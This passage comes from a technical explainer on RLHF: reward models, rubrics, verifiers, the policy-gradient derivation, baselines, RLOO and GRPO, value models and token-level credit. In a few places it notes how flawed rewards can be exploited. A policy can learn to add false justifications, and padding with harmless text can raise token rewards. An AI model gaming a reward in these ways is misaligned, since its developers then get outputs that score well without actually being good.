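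NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the second kind in detail. The team also used reinforcement learning to train this reward model, starting from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight reasoning model. Given a conversation and two possible responses, the reward model writes about the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6, where 1 means that the first response is far better. In training, its own reward fell by one for each point of difference between its scores or ranking and the human ones, and by ten if its output had the wrong format.

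Training the policy required a number for each response, not just for pairs. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons. Instead, the reward model compared each response with the next one in a circle, which took 16. Each response was shown first in one comparison and second in the other, to reduce any advantage from its position. Its base reward was the average of its scores from the two comparisons. If both responses in a comparison scored 4 and the ranking was 2, a tie-breaking rule changed their scores to 5.5 and 2.5.

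With this method, a response's reward depends partly on which responses are next to it in the circle, whereas a scalar model's reward depends only on the prompt and response. NVIDIA has since tried other arrangements. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) the judge compares all pairs of responses, and in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) it compares every response with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4.

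*Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley-Terry models. On RewardBench 2, however, the best scalar model scored 84.1% overall, compared with 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a prompted judge, although Gemini was much better on mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%). Writing a judgement also takes far more computation than producing one number.

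Another approach is to write down what a good response should contain. A rubric is a list of such criteria, usually with weights, and a language model checks which ones the response meets. In the basic version in *V-Rubrics* (2026), the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $s_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. A rubric for the prime-number question might give 3 points for stating that 91 is not prime, 2 for a correct factorisation and 1 for brevity. A bare "No" earns 4/6, or 0.67, while "Yes" with a short false reason earns 1/6, or 0.17. The two responses scored the same in the earlier example, so here the rubric corrects the error of rewarding an explanation without checking it.

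Language models can write the rubrics. In *MatrixReward* (2026), one model writes three to five weighted criteria for each prompt and another applies them. The quality of the reward then depends on both models. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that moderately sized models often apply complex rubrics poorly, so it first trains its judge to match the median verdict of several stronger models. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which adapts its criteria to each pair of responses, averaged 89.4 on four reward-model benchmarks, 5.1 points above the strongest open scalar model.

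AI models can also supply comparisons for an ordinary scalar model. The loss stays the same, but the score then predicts the AI's choices, including any biases in those choices. InternLM2-7B-Reward learned from more than 2.4 million comparisons, some from people and some from AI, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). *WildReward* (2026) learns from users' reactions to responses in real conversations instead of comparisons, with results similar to or better than those of conventional reward models.

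### Which tasks use a learned reward

Recent reports on open-weight models from NVIDIA and DeepSeek divide tasks by how easily a program can check the result. *Nemotron 3 Nano* lists about 350,000 tasks for training with verifiers, of which about 15,000 use a language model to judge the response. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds a stage in which the model repairs real software and gets a reward of 1 if its changes pass the tests. Both Nemotron models also train on human preferences with a generative reward model. The table shows the main types of task.

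| Task | Source of the reward | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Competition programming | Tests run on the finished program | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |
| Software repair | The project's own tests | *Nemotron 3 Super* |
| Mathematics and science | A language model checks the answer | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |
| Output in a fixed format | A program checks the format | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
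| Office and banking tasks with tools | A program checks the final state of a database | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
| Subtle instructions, questions on long documents | A language model judges the response | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
| General conversation | Generative reward model trained on human preferences | *Nemotron 3 Nano*, *Nemotron 3 Super* |

The boundary between verifiers and reward models is blurry. A language model checking a mathematical answer can make mistakes that a simple program would not, but it can also recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. Verifiers can miss much of what a user wants. For output in a fixed format, *Nemotron 3 Nano* rewards only the format, so an inaccurate summary in the right format gets the same reward as an accurate one.

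*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also uses rules and tests where it can. For everything else, it replaces scalar reward models with a generative reward model that scores responses using rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write responses and to judge them. DeepSeek reports that this requires only a small and varied set of human annotations, whereas Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for 33,000 prompts.

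## From a score to changed next-token probabilities

The policy gradient connects the score of a whole response to the probabilities of single tokens. It is the direction in which changing the weights raises the expected score fastest, and a program can estimate it from responses sampled from the policy.

### Deriving the gradient

For one prompt $x$, the expected score of a policy with weights $\theta$ is

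$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

The sum runs over every possible response $y$. A change in the weights affects how often the policy writes a response, but not the score which that response would get. The gradient, written $\nabla$, is the list of derivatives with respect to each weight, and it therefore applies only to the probabilities:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y R(x, y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

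Nobody can compute this sum, since there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of just 24 GPT-2 tokens. Sampling doesn't help yet either, because the terms are not weighted by the probability of each response. The log-derivative identity fixes this. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

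This is an average over the policy's own responses, so a program can sample a few of them and average the results. Writing the log-probability of the response as a sum over its tokens gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(x, y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Each term of the inner sum is the direction of weight change that makes one sampled token more likely after the text before it. The same score multiplies every term.

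Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the formula for decision processes in general, where the probability of an episode also includes the probabilities of the first state and of the transitions between states. These factors drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the weights. Wendler (2023), in *Policy gradient ascent for policies parametrized by LLMs*, gets the same gradient from the token-level and response-level views.

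Williams (1992) introduced this method, REINFORCE, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The name stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility", where the three factors are the step size, the score minus a baseline, and the gradient of the log-probability. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that raises the expected reward. He also covered episodes with a single reward at the end, where he found learning especially slow because every step gets an equal share of the credit or blame. Some later methods compute a separate advantage for each token.

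### No gradient through the reward model or the sampling

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which passes derivatives backwards from the loss through every computation that led to it. RLHF keeps the reward model's weights fixed and treats its score as a plain number in the formula, so no derivatives pass from the score through the reward model and the response to the policy. The same formula therefore works with a verifier or a person's rating in place of the reward model.

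Derivatives cannot pass from the response back to the policy because a random draw selects each token. Suppose a program draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses "Yes" if the number is below 0.6. If it draws 0.35, raising the probability of "Yes" to 0.601 changes neither the token nor the score, so the derivative is zero. If it draws 0.6005, the same change turns "No" into "Yes" and the score jumps, so there is no usable slope there either. Token choices change abruptly, but Williams showed that derivatives can pass through some random draws whose results change smoothly, such as a normally distributed number computed as a mean plus scaled noise, which changes smoothly with the mean.

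The drawback of REINFORCE is noise. *Backpropagation through the Void* (2017) explains that the method uses only the final outcome and no information about how the reward depends on the sample. A score of 1 for "Yes" with a false reason doesn't show which word lowered the score or what would have scored higher. That information can come only from comparing many responses during training.

### How the logits move

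The gradient of a token's log-probability has a simple form at the level of logits. Let $a$ be the sampled token, $p_v$ the probability of token $v$, $\eta$ the step size and $A$ the number that multiplies the gradient. If we treat the logits as numbers that training can adjust directly, one update changes them by

$$\Delta z_a = \eta A (1 - p_a), \qquad \Delta z_v = -\eta A\, p_v \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

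*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) and *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) both derive this result. $A$ is the score itself in the basic formula, but in practice it is usually the advantage, which is the response's score minus the policy's average score for that prompt.

In the earlier example, the tokens after "The capital of France is" were "Paris", "a" and "located", with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the policy samples "located" and the response has an advantage of 1. With a step size of 1, the logit of "located" rises by 0.91, while the logits of "Paris" and "a" fall by 0.67 and 0.24. If the policy had sampled "Paris" with the same advantage, its logit would have risen by only 0.33. An unlikely token's logit changes more each time the token is sampled, but this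 happens less often.

With an advantage of −1, all the signs reverse. The logit of "located" falls by 0.91, and the logit of "Paris" rises the most. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that, in general, when training penalises a token, the most likely alternative gets the largest increase in its logit. The new probabilities are 0.79 for "Paris", 0.19 for "a" and 0.02 for "located". Even "a" has become less likely, because its logit rose less than that of "Paris". The bad score was evidence only against "located", but all the probability that "located" and "a" lost went to "Paris", which was already the most likely token.

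### The same gradient as supervised learning

Lowering the cross-entropy loss moves the weights along $\sum_t \nabla \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$. This is the inner sum of the policy gradient with a weight of 1. The correct token's logit rises by one minus its probability, and every other logit falls by its own probability. In Lambert's sample code, the policy-gradient loss is the negative of each response's summed log-probability times its advantage.

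Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary fine-tuning in who wrote the text and what weight it gets. Only reinforcement learning uses negative weights, and these can be enough on their own to improve a model. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B using only its incorrect responses to mathematics problems. It then solved 94.0% of test problems on the first try, compared with 93.9% after training on both correct and incorrect responses with the GRPO algorithm. The model already solved 94.5% in a separate reasoning mode, so the penalties may mainly have led it to use an ability it already had.

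If all of the policy's own responses get a weight of 1, training on them doesn't change the policy on average. If "Yes" has probability 0.6, its logit rises by 0.4 in the 60% of cases where the policy samples it and falls by 0.6 in the other 40%, so the changes cancel. Training on another writer's text does change the policy, because the token frequencies in that text differ from the policy's probabilities. When the policy trains on its own unfiltered text, only differences in weight can change it systematically.

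### Why a baseline is harmless

The same cancellation means that training can subtract a reference level, the baseline $b$, from every score without changing the expected gradient. The extra term is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

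The second step applies the log-derivative identity in reverse, and the last follows because probabilities add up to 1. The proof works only if the baseline does not depend on the sampled response, since otherwise $b$ could not move outside the sum. The baseline may depend on the prompt and, as Han and Hu point out, on other responses sampled independently for the same prompt.

A baseline does affect the noise. The four responses to "Is 91 a prime number?" had an average score of 0.9. The table shows how each response would change the logit of "Yes" as the first token, with a step size of 1.

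| Response | Probability | Score | No baseline | Baseline of 0.9 | 10 added to all scores, no baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.36 | +4.0 |
| Yes, with a reason | 0.3 | 1 | +0.40 | +0.04 | +4.4 |
| No | 0.3 | 1 | −0.60 | −0.06 | −6.6 |
| No, with a reason | 0.1 | 3 | −1.80 | −1.26 | −7.8 |
| Average | | 0.9 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

The average change is −0.24 in every case, but the variance of the individual updates is 0.42 without a baseline, 0.14 with one, and 29.7 after adding 10 to the scores. In the last case every response has a high positive score, so each update strongly reinforces whatever the policy wrote, and the average is the small difference left after large updates in opposite directions mostly cancel. If the baseline also rises by 10, the updates return to those in the "Baseline of 0.9" column. Only differences between scores then matter, so the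 arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores has no effect.

*Residual Advantage* (2026) shows that the baseline with the least noise is a weighted average of the scores, in which responses with larger log-probability gradients count for more. *MMR1* (2025) gives the plain average instead, which is nearly right. For the first token in the example, the weighted average is 1.1 and the plain average is 0.9, but using the weighted average lowers the variance only from 0.142 to 0.132.

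Williams wrote that his theory gave no basis for choosing between baselines, although experiments clearly favoured ones that adapt to recent rewards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the choice in language models that got 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. With a baseline of 0, only correct responses affect training, and with a baseline of 1, only incorrect ones do. Both gave about the same first-try accuracy as the group average, as the proof predicts for large batches. Zhu and colleagues had found a big difference, and training on correct responses alone did not improve Qwen3-4B at all. They made several updates on each batch of responses, so the later updates used text from a slightly outdated policy. The proof does not apply exactly in that case, which could explain the disagreement.

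### Baselines from a group of responses

The policy's true average score for a prompt is unknown, but a few responses to the same prompt give an estimate. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, did this for a network that plans short routes through a set of points. They compared each route with other sampled routes through the same points. Ahmadian and colleagues later used the method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), for RLHF. If $K$ responses have scores $R_1, \ldots, R_K$, the advantage of response $i$ is its score minus the average of the others:

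$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses the average $\bar{R}$ of the whole group and also divides by the standard deviation of the scores. A variant named Dr. GRPO leaves out the division:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_K)}, \qquad A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = R_i - \bar{R}$$

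Suppose the policy writes each of the four responses about 91 once, so the scores are 0, 1, 1 and 3. Their average is 1.25 and their standard deviation is 1.09. Without the score of 3, the average is 0.67.

| Score | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.67 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3 | +2.33 | +1.75 | +1.61 |

None of these methods trains a value model, and each gives all tokens of a response the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives GRPO as REINFORCE with a group average as the baseline. The derivation leaves out GRPO's KL penalty and its limit on the size of each update.

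The group average includes the response's own score, which breaks the condition in the proof, but the effect is small. Every RLOO advantage in the table is 4/3 of the Dr. GRPO one, and *Dr. Kernel* (2026) shows that, in general, including a response's own score multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/K$. For a group of 16, that is a reduction of about 6%, which a slightly larger step size offsets. *Le Critique* (2026) also considers the bias unproblematic. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) says to expect RLOO runs to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind".

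Small groups also add noise. The group in the table contains the policy's rarest and best response, so its average is 1.25 rather than the true 0.9. A plain "No" therefore gets a negative advantage, even though it scores 0.1 above the true average. Such errors cancel out over many groups.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger change, because it affects how much each prompt counts. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.03 give the same GRPO advantages as 0, 1, 1 and 3. If a verifier scores each of eight responses 0 or 1, a correct response gets an advantage of 2.65 when it is the only correct one and 1 when four are correct. Without the division, these advantages would be 0.875 and 0.5. Lambert describes this as a trade-off. Division favours prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, but these include the hardest problems, where a rare success may be worth learning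 from. If all the scores in a group are equal, subtracting the average leaves every advantage at zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### One update, worked through

We can now calculate a full update for the prime-number example, again treating the logits as free parameters. The gradient for each logit, averaged over all possible samples, is the probability of reaching the state times the probability of the token times the token's advantage. The advantage is the expected score after the token minus the expected score before it.

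At the first token, the expected score is 0.9. It falls to 0.5 after "Yes" and rises to 1.5 after "No". The expected gradients are therefore

- for "Yes", 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.24
- for "No", 0.4 × (1.5 − 0.9) = +0.24

After "Yes", which the policy reaches with probability 0.6, the gradient for stopping is 0.6 × 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.15, and the gradient for giving a reason is +0.15. After "No", the gradient for stopping is 0.4 × 0.75 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.15, and the gradient for giving a reason is again +0.15.

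One step of size 1 adds these numbers to the logits. The probability of starting with "Yes" falls from 0.60 to 0.48. The probability of giving a reason rises from 0.50 to 0.57 after "Yes" and from 0.25 to 0.31 after "No". The four responses change as follows.

| Response | Score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Yes, with a reason | 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
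| No | 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| No, with a reason | 3 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The expected score rises from 0.90 to about 1.12, and the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.40 to 0.52. "Yes" with a reason and "No" alone had the same score and initial probability, but "Yes" with a reason becomes rarer and "No" alone becomes more common because they share their first tokens with different responses. "Yes" usually leads to low scores, so every response that begins with it loses some probability.

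The update also passes the reward model's mistake on to the policy. After writing "Yes", the policy is now more likely to add a false reason for that wrong answer, because the reward model scored adding one higher than stopping.

In a real network, the logits for all texts depend on the same weights, so an update for one prompt also changes the responses to others. This lets the policy learn general habits, such as checking for factors, but it can also spread bad ones. Real updates also rely on samples instead of exact averages. Williams warned that a simple learner of this kind can by chance settle permanently on a worse action, even if the expected change always favours the best one.

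### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

If we divide all the scores for the 91 prompt by 100, the order of the responses and the reward model's accuracy stay the same. But the gradient for "Yes" shrinks from −0.24 to −0.0024, and one step lowers its probability only from 0.600 to 0.599. A larger step size would fix this case. The problem is harder to fix if a reward model separates readable text from gibberish by a wide margin but gives nearly equal scores to all the readable responses, which are the only ones the policy writes.

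*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this using reward variance, the average squared difference between the score of each of the policy's responses to a prompt and their mean score. It is 0.69 in the original 91 example. High reward variance means that the scores clearly separate the responses. It is different from high variance in the gradient estimate, which hurts learning and which a baseline reduces.

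They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds however accurate the reward model is, and it applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's score.

Another of their theorems compares two extreme reward models. One ranks every pair of responses correctly but gives almost equal scores to the likely ones, so learning can take arbitrarily long. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good response much higher than all the rest, so the policy quickly learns to write that response. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for every response, which real language models don't have.

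Razin and colleagues used RLOO to train a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. In place of human judgement, they used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, each with a different share of responses from the policy itself, and made a sixth by narrowing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The scores of all six were normalised to a common scale.

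The sixth reward model was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of 0.11. The other five ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly, with variances from 0.31 to 0.63. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training with one of the imperfect models worked better than training directly on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26.

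After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the score used for training and 0.83 with the rise in true reward. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.40 with the rise in true reward, but this is partly due to the artificial sixth model, and six reward models are a small sample. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the true reward best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, when the true reward levels off sooner with an imperfect reward model and may start to fall.

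In another experiment with four public reward models, the best one depended on which language model was being trained. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. This may help explain why Malik and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy predicted the results of choosing the best of 16 responses much better than it predicted the results of PPO. Choosing the best response depends only on the order of the scores, while the policy gradient also depends on the gaps between them.

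Multiplying the scores is not a general solution because it amplifies the gradient's noise as much as its signal. Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments, and the pattern stayed the same. *ReDit* (2025) instead adds random noise to rewards that take only a few values, and reports faster learning. But noise unrelated to the response cannot separate good responses from bad ones. Like a baseline, it averages out of the expected gradient, at least before any division by the standard deviation, so the benefit probably has another cause.

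Large gaps between scores can also separate the wrong responses. If each response had its own logit, the expected change in that logit would be proportional to the response's probability times its advantage. A common, mediocre response can therefore gain faster than a rare, excellent one. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) simulated a policy with one response worth 1, another worth 0.8 and the rest worth −1. When the 0.8 response was much more likely at the start, the policy first concentrated on it and then stalled. The policy reached the best response sooner when the 0.8 response was wrongly scored at −1.

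They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb. If one instruction started out much easier for the model, giving half credit for following either one could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. Shang and colleagues also revised the usual accuracy measure to ignore ranking errors that should do no harm. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the revised measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4.

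## Dividing the credit among the tokens

Suppose the policy answers "Is 91 a prime number?" with "Yes" and a false reason. This response scores 1 and the policy's average score for the prompt is 0.9, so the response has an advantage of +0.1. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO give every token of a response the same advantage, so the update reinforces both "Yes" and the reason.

But "Yes" was a mistake. It lowered the expected score from 0.9 to 0.5, so its own advantage is −0.4. The reason then raised the score from an expected 0.5 to 1, an advantage of +0.5. The two add up to +0.1, and the response's score gives only this sum. Working out how much each token contributed is the credit assignment problem.

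### Even credit is right on average but noisy

Half of the responses that begin with "Yes" stop there and have an advantage of −0.9. The other half give a reason and have an advantage of +0.1. The average is −0.4, which is the advantage of "Yes" itself. Giving every token in a response the same credit therefore makes "Yes" less likely in the long run, although some single updates make it more likely.

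The same holds for the second token. After "Yes", even credit gives −0.9 to stopping and +0.1 to the reason, while their true advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. In both cases, the gap between the two options is 1. Adding the same amount to the credit for every option in a state works like a baseline, so it doesn't change the average update.

Even credit makes the updates noisier. With a step size of 1 and true token advantages, an update after "Yes" raises the logit of the reason by 0.25, whether the policy samples the reason or stops. With even credit, the logit rises by 0.05 in one case and 0.45 in the other. For the first token, the variance of the change in the logit of "Yes" is 0.142 with even credit and 0.010 with token advantages, so even credit needs about 15 times as many samples for an equally precise estimate. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the credit for each token also depends on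 how the other 999 happened to be sampled.

### Value models and generalised advantage estimation

PPO reduces this noise with a value model, which predicts the average score that an unfinished response will go on to receive. In the example, a perfect value model would predict 0.9 for the prompt, 0.5 after "Yes" and 1.5 after "No".

The value model learns from the same responses as the policy. In the simplest version, training lowers the squared difference between its prediction at each position and the score $R$ that the response eventually received:

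$$L_V = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V(s_t) - R\big)^2$$

After "Yes", the score is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the prediction with the lowest loss is 0.5.

The change in prediction from one token to the next gives an estimate of that token's advantage. With a discount factor of 1, this estimate, the temporal-difference residual, is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the token itself, and $V$ is zero once the response has ended. A perfect value model gives −0.4 for "Yes" and +0.5 for the reason. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the standard method in PPO, adds later residuals with shrinking weights:

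$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{i=0}^{T-t} \lambda^i\, \delta_{t+i}$$

The developer chooses λ between 0 and 1. At 0, only the immediate change in the prediction counts. At 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the sum becomes $R - V(s_t)$, the actual score minus the prediction before the token. The table shows the results for "Yes" with a reason.

| λ | Credit for "Yes" | Credit for the reason |
|---|---|---|
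| 0 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | +0.5 |
| 0.95 | +0.075 | +0.5 |
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

Even at λ = 1, the reason gets +0.5 instead of +0.1, because the prediction of 0.5 already reflects the bad first token. Lower values of λ also reduce the effect of chance in later tokens, but they make the credit depend more on the value model.

Suppose the value model predicts 0.9 for every unfinished response. At λ = 0, "Yes" always gets zero credit, so the policy never learns to avoid it. At λ = 1, both tokens get +0.1, which is the equal credit described earlier, noisy but unbiased.

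### Why value models are hard to train on text

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* explains that a value model has to infer from an unfinished response both what would earn a high reward and what the policy is likely to write next. For a hard maths problem, it has to infer the answer and predict whether the policy will reach it.

The value model also has little to learn from. If a response of 5,000 tokens contains a mistake that the policy later corrects, and the final answer is right, the target is 1 at every position, including just after the mistake. The value model can learn that the mistake was bad only from similar responses that ended badly, and long responses are rarely similar to each other.

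*Hista and Numca* tested how accurately a value model learns to predict reward under these conditions. The experiment froze a Qwen2.5 policy with 1.5 billion weights, trained PPO's value model on the policy's responses to maths problems, and tested it on about 5,000 unfinished responses. The reference value for each was the average reward of 20 fresh continuations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the value model's average error on new problems was 0.161 with λ = 1 and 0.169 with λ = 0.95. For comparison, predicting the average reward of the whole group of responses at every position gave an error of 0.164. Even on problems it had trained on, the value model's error fell only to 0.152.

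Most of the value network's predictions were also close to the group average. It had apparently learned how hard each problem was for the policy, but not much about which steps helped. In that case, PPO assigns nearly the same credit as GRPO but requires training another large network.

Before the value model evaluates an unfinished response, the in-context approach gives it complete responses to the same prompt, together with their rewards. These examples show what counts as correct and how the policy usually proceeds. The policy is not given them during training, so it does not need them afterward.

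The extra responses must be independent of the one being evaluated, for the same reason that a baseline must not depend on the sampled response. When the researchers included the response's own reward, the value model just repeated it. Every advantage would then be zero, and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

With a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion weights, the extra responses cut the error from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of a response, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle and from 0.05 to 0.02 at the end. If these are squared errors, as the paper describes them, the ordinary value model did worse in the middle than always guessing 0.5, which gives an error of at most 0.25.

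The researchers then trained the policy on 1,024 new responses with each method. AIME 2025 is a set of competition problems, and MATH-500 is a broader, easier test.

| Method | λ | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 9.5% | 72.4% |
| GRPO | – | 19.0% | 79.6% |
| PPO, ordinary value model | 0.99 | 17.3% | 78.9% |
| PPO, ordinary value model | 0 | 11.5% | 71.5% |
| PPO, in-context value model | 0.99 | 16.6% | 79.8% |
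| PPO, in-context value model | 0 | 29.3% | 84.7% |

As in the example, relying fully on a poor value model is harmful. Relying on an accurate one gave the best result by far, and the benefit disappeared when λ was near 1. The comparison with GRPO is slightly uneven, because both value models first learned from a large collection of earlier responses that GRPO did not use. But the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain, because the ordinary value model learned from it too. The experiment covers one small model, one subject and a single short round of training with a fixed value model.

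Hista, the more general of the two methods in *Hista and Numca*, estimates the value of an unfinished response without a value model. It averages the final rewards of other responses to the same prompt, giving more weight to those with similar internal representations in the policy network. On general maths problems, its estimates had an error of 0.145, compared with 0.187 for PPO's value model and 0.208 for the group average. Adding Hista to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raised the average score on eight maths tests by only 0.5 to 1.6 points for five sizes of Qwen2.5, and lowered it by 0.4 points for one size of Qwen3.

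In the same tests, the average reward of just three fresh continuations from a given point was a more accurate estimate of its value than any of these methods produced. *VinePPO* estimates values this way. However, three continuations from each of 100 points in a response require generating 300 more pieces of text.

### Rewards for single tokens

Another approach replaces the single reward at the end with a reward for every token. The most obvious version runs the reward model on each prefix of the response and rewards each token by how much it changes the score. These changes add up to the final score minus the score of an empty response, so the ranking of complete responses stays the same.

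*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method, RED, with GRPO on Qwen3-14B. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, the model trained with RED won 13.2% of comparisons with reference responses, and the one trained with GRPO won 37.4%. Hu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but RED's poor result is plausible because every token's reward depends on two scores for unfinished text, and reward models may be unreliable on such text.

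**Attention.** Chan and colleagues use the reward model only on the complete response and divide its score according to attention. Attention is the part of the network that determines how much each position draws on every other position. If $\alpha_t$ is the share of the last layer's attention that goes to token $t$ when the reward model computes its score $R$, the token's reward is

$$r_t = \beta\, \alpha_t R + (1-\beta)\, R \cdot [t = T]$$

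The last term assigns the rest of the score to the final token, as usual, and $\beta$ sets the split. The network already computes attention, so this adds almost no computation.

Chan and colleagues prove that the best policy under the new rewards is also the best under the original reward. This holds because the shares add up to 1, so each response earns the same total as before. They report faster and more stable training on three tasks.

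Although the optimum is unchanged, an individual update may not move the policy towards it. PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onwards, because a token normally cannot affect earlier rewards. Here it can, because the score and the attention shares depend on the whole response. Suppose the policy has written "No" and can either stop, for a score of 1, or give a reason, for a score of 3. If stopping gets half the attention in the short response, it gets a reward of 0.5. If "No" gets 90% of the attention in the longer response, the reason and everything after it get only 0.3. With $\beta = 1$, the update would favour stopping, even though giving a reason scores higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the rewards would be 0.75 for stopping and 1.65 for the reason, so the update would favour giving the reason.

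Attention also shows only which tokens the reward model used, not whether they raised or lowered the score. If "Yes" with a reason scores 1, both tokens get a positive reward, even if one of them lowered the score.

**Preference training.** *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) gets token rewards from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. A token's reward is higher if the DPO-trained model gives it a higher probability than the reference model does. This works because a language model trained on preferences implicitly contains a reward for each token. PPO then trains the policy on these rewards. This method beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, and matched it with an eighth of the data.

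**Edits.** *TLCR* (2024) starts from pairs of chosen and rejected responses. GPT-4 improves each rejected response with as few changes as possible. Tokens that it removes or replaces are labelled negative, tokens that it adds are labelled positive, and the rest are neutral. A second network learns to predict these labels. During PPO, each token's reward is $2D - 1$, where $D$ is the network's estimated probability that the token is positive, so rewards range from −1 to +1. This could give "Yes" a negative reward and a sound factorisation a positive one. But the rewards no longer add up to a score for the whole response. A token with a 60% estimated probability of being positive gets a reward of 0.2, and ten such tokens add 2 to the total, so the policy may increase its reward by adding harmless text.

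**Reward-model gradients.** The method that Hu and colleagues propose keeps GRPO's advantage for the response but gives some tokens more weight. Unlike ordinary RLHF, it also passes derivatives back through the frozen reward model, to estimate how the score would change if a sampled token became more likely. If this estimate is $d_t$ and the response has advantage $A$ and $T$ tokens, the token's advantage is

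$$\tilde{A}_t = A \cdot w_t, \qquad w_t = T \cdot \frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{A d_k/\tau}}$$

The weights average 1 within a response, and the setting $\tau$ limits each weight to a maximum, which was 4 in the main experiments. In one bad response, the policy named a search engine from insufficient clues. "Google" got a high weight, so the update suppressed that guess especially strongly.

The table shows win rates after training on the same number of responses.

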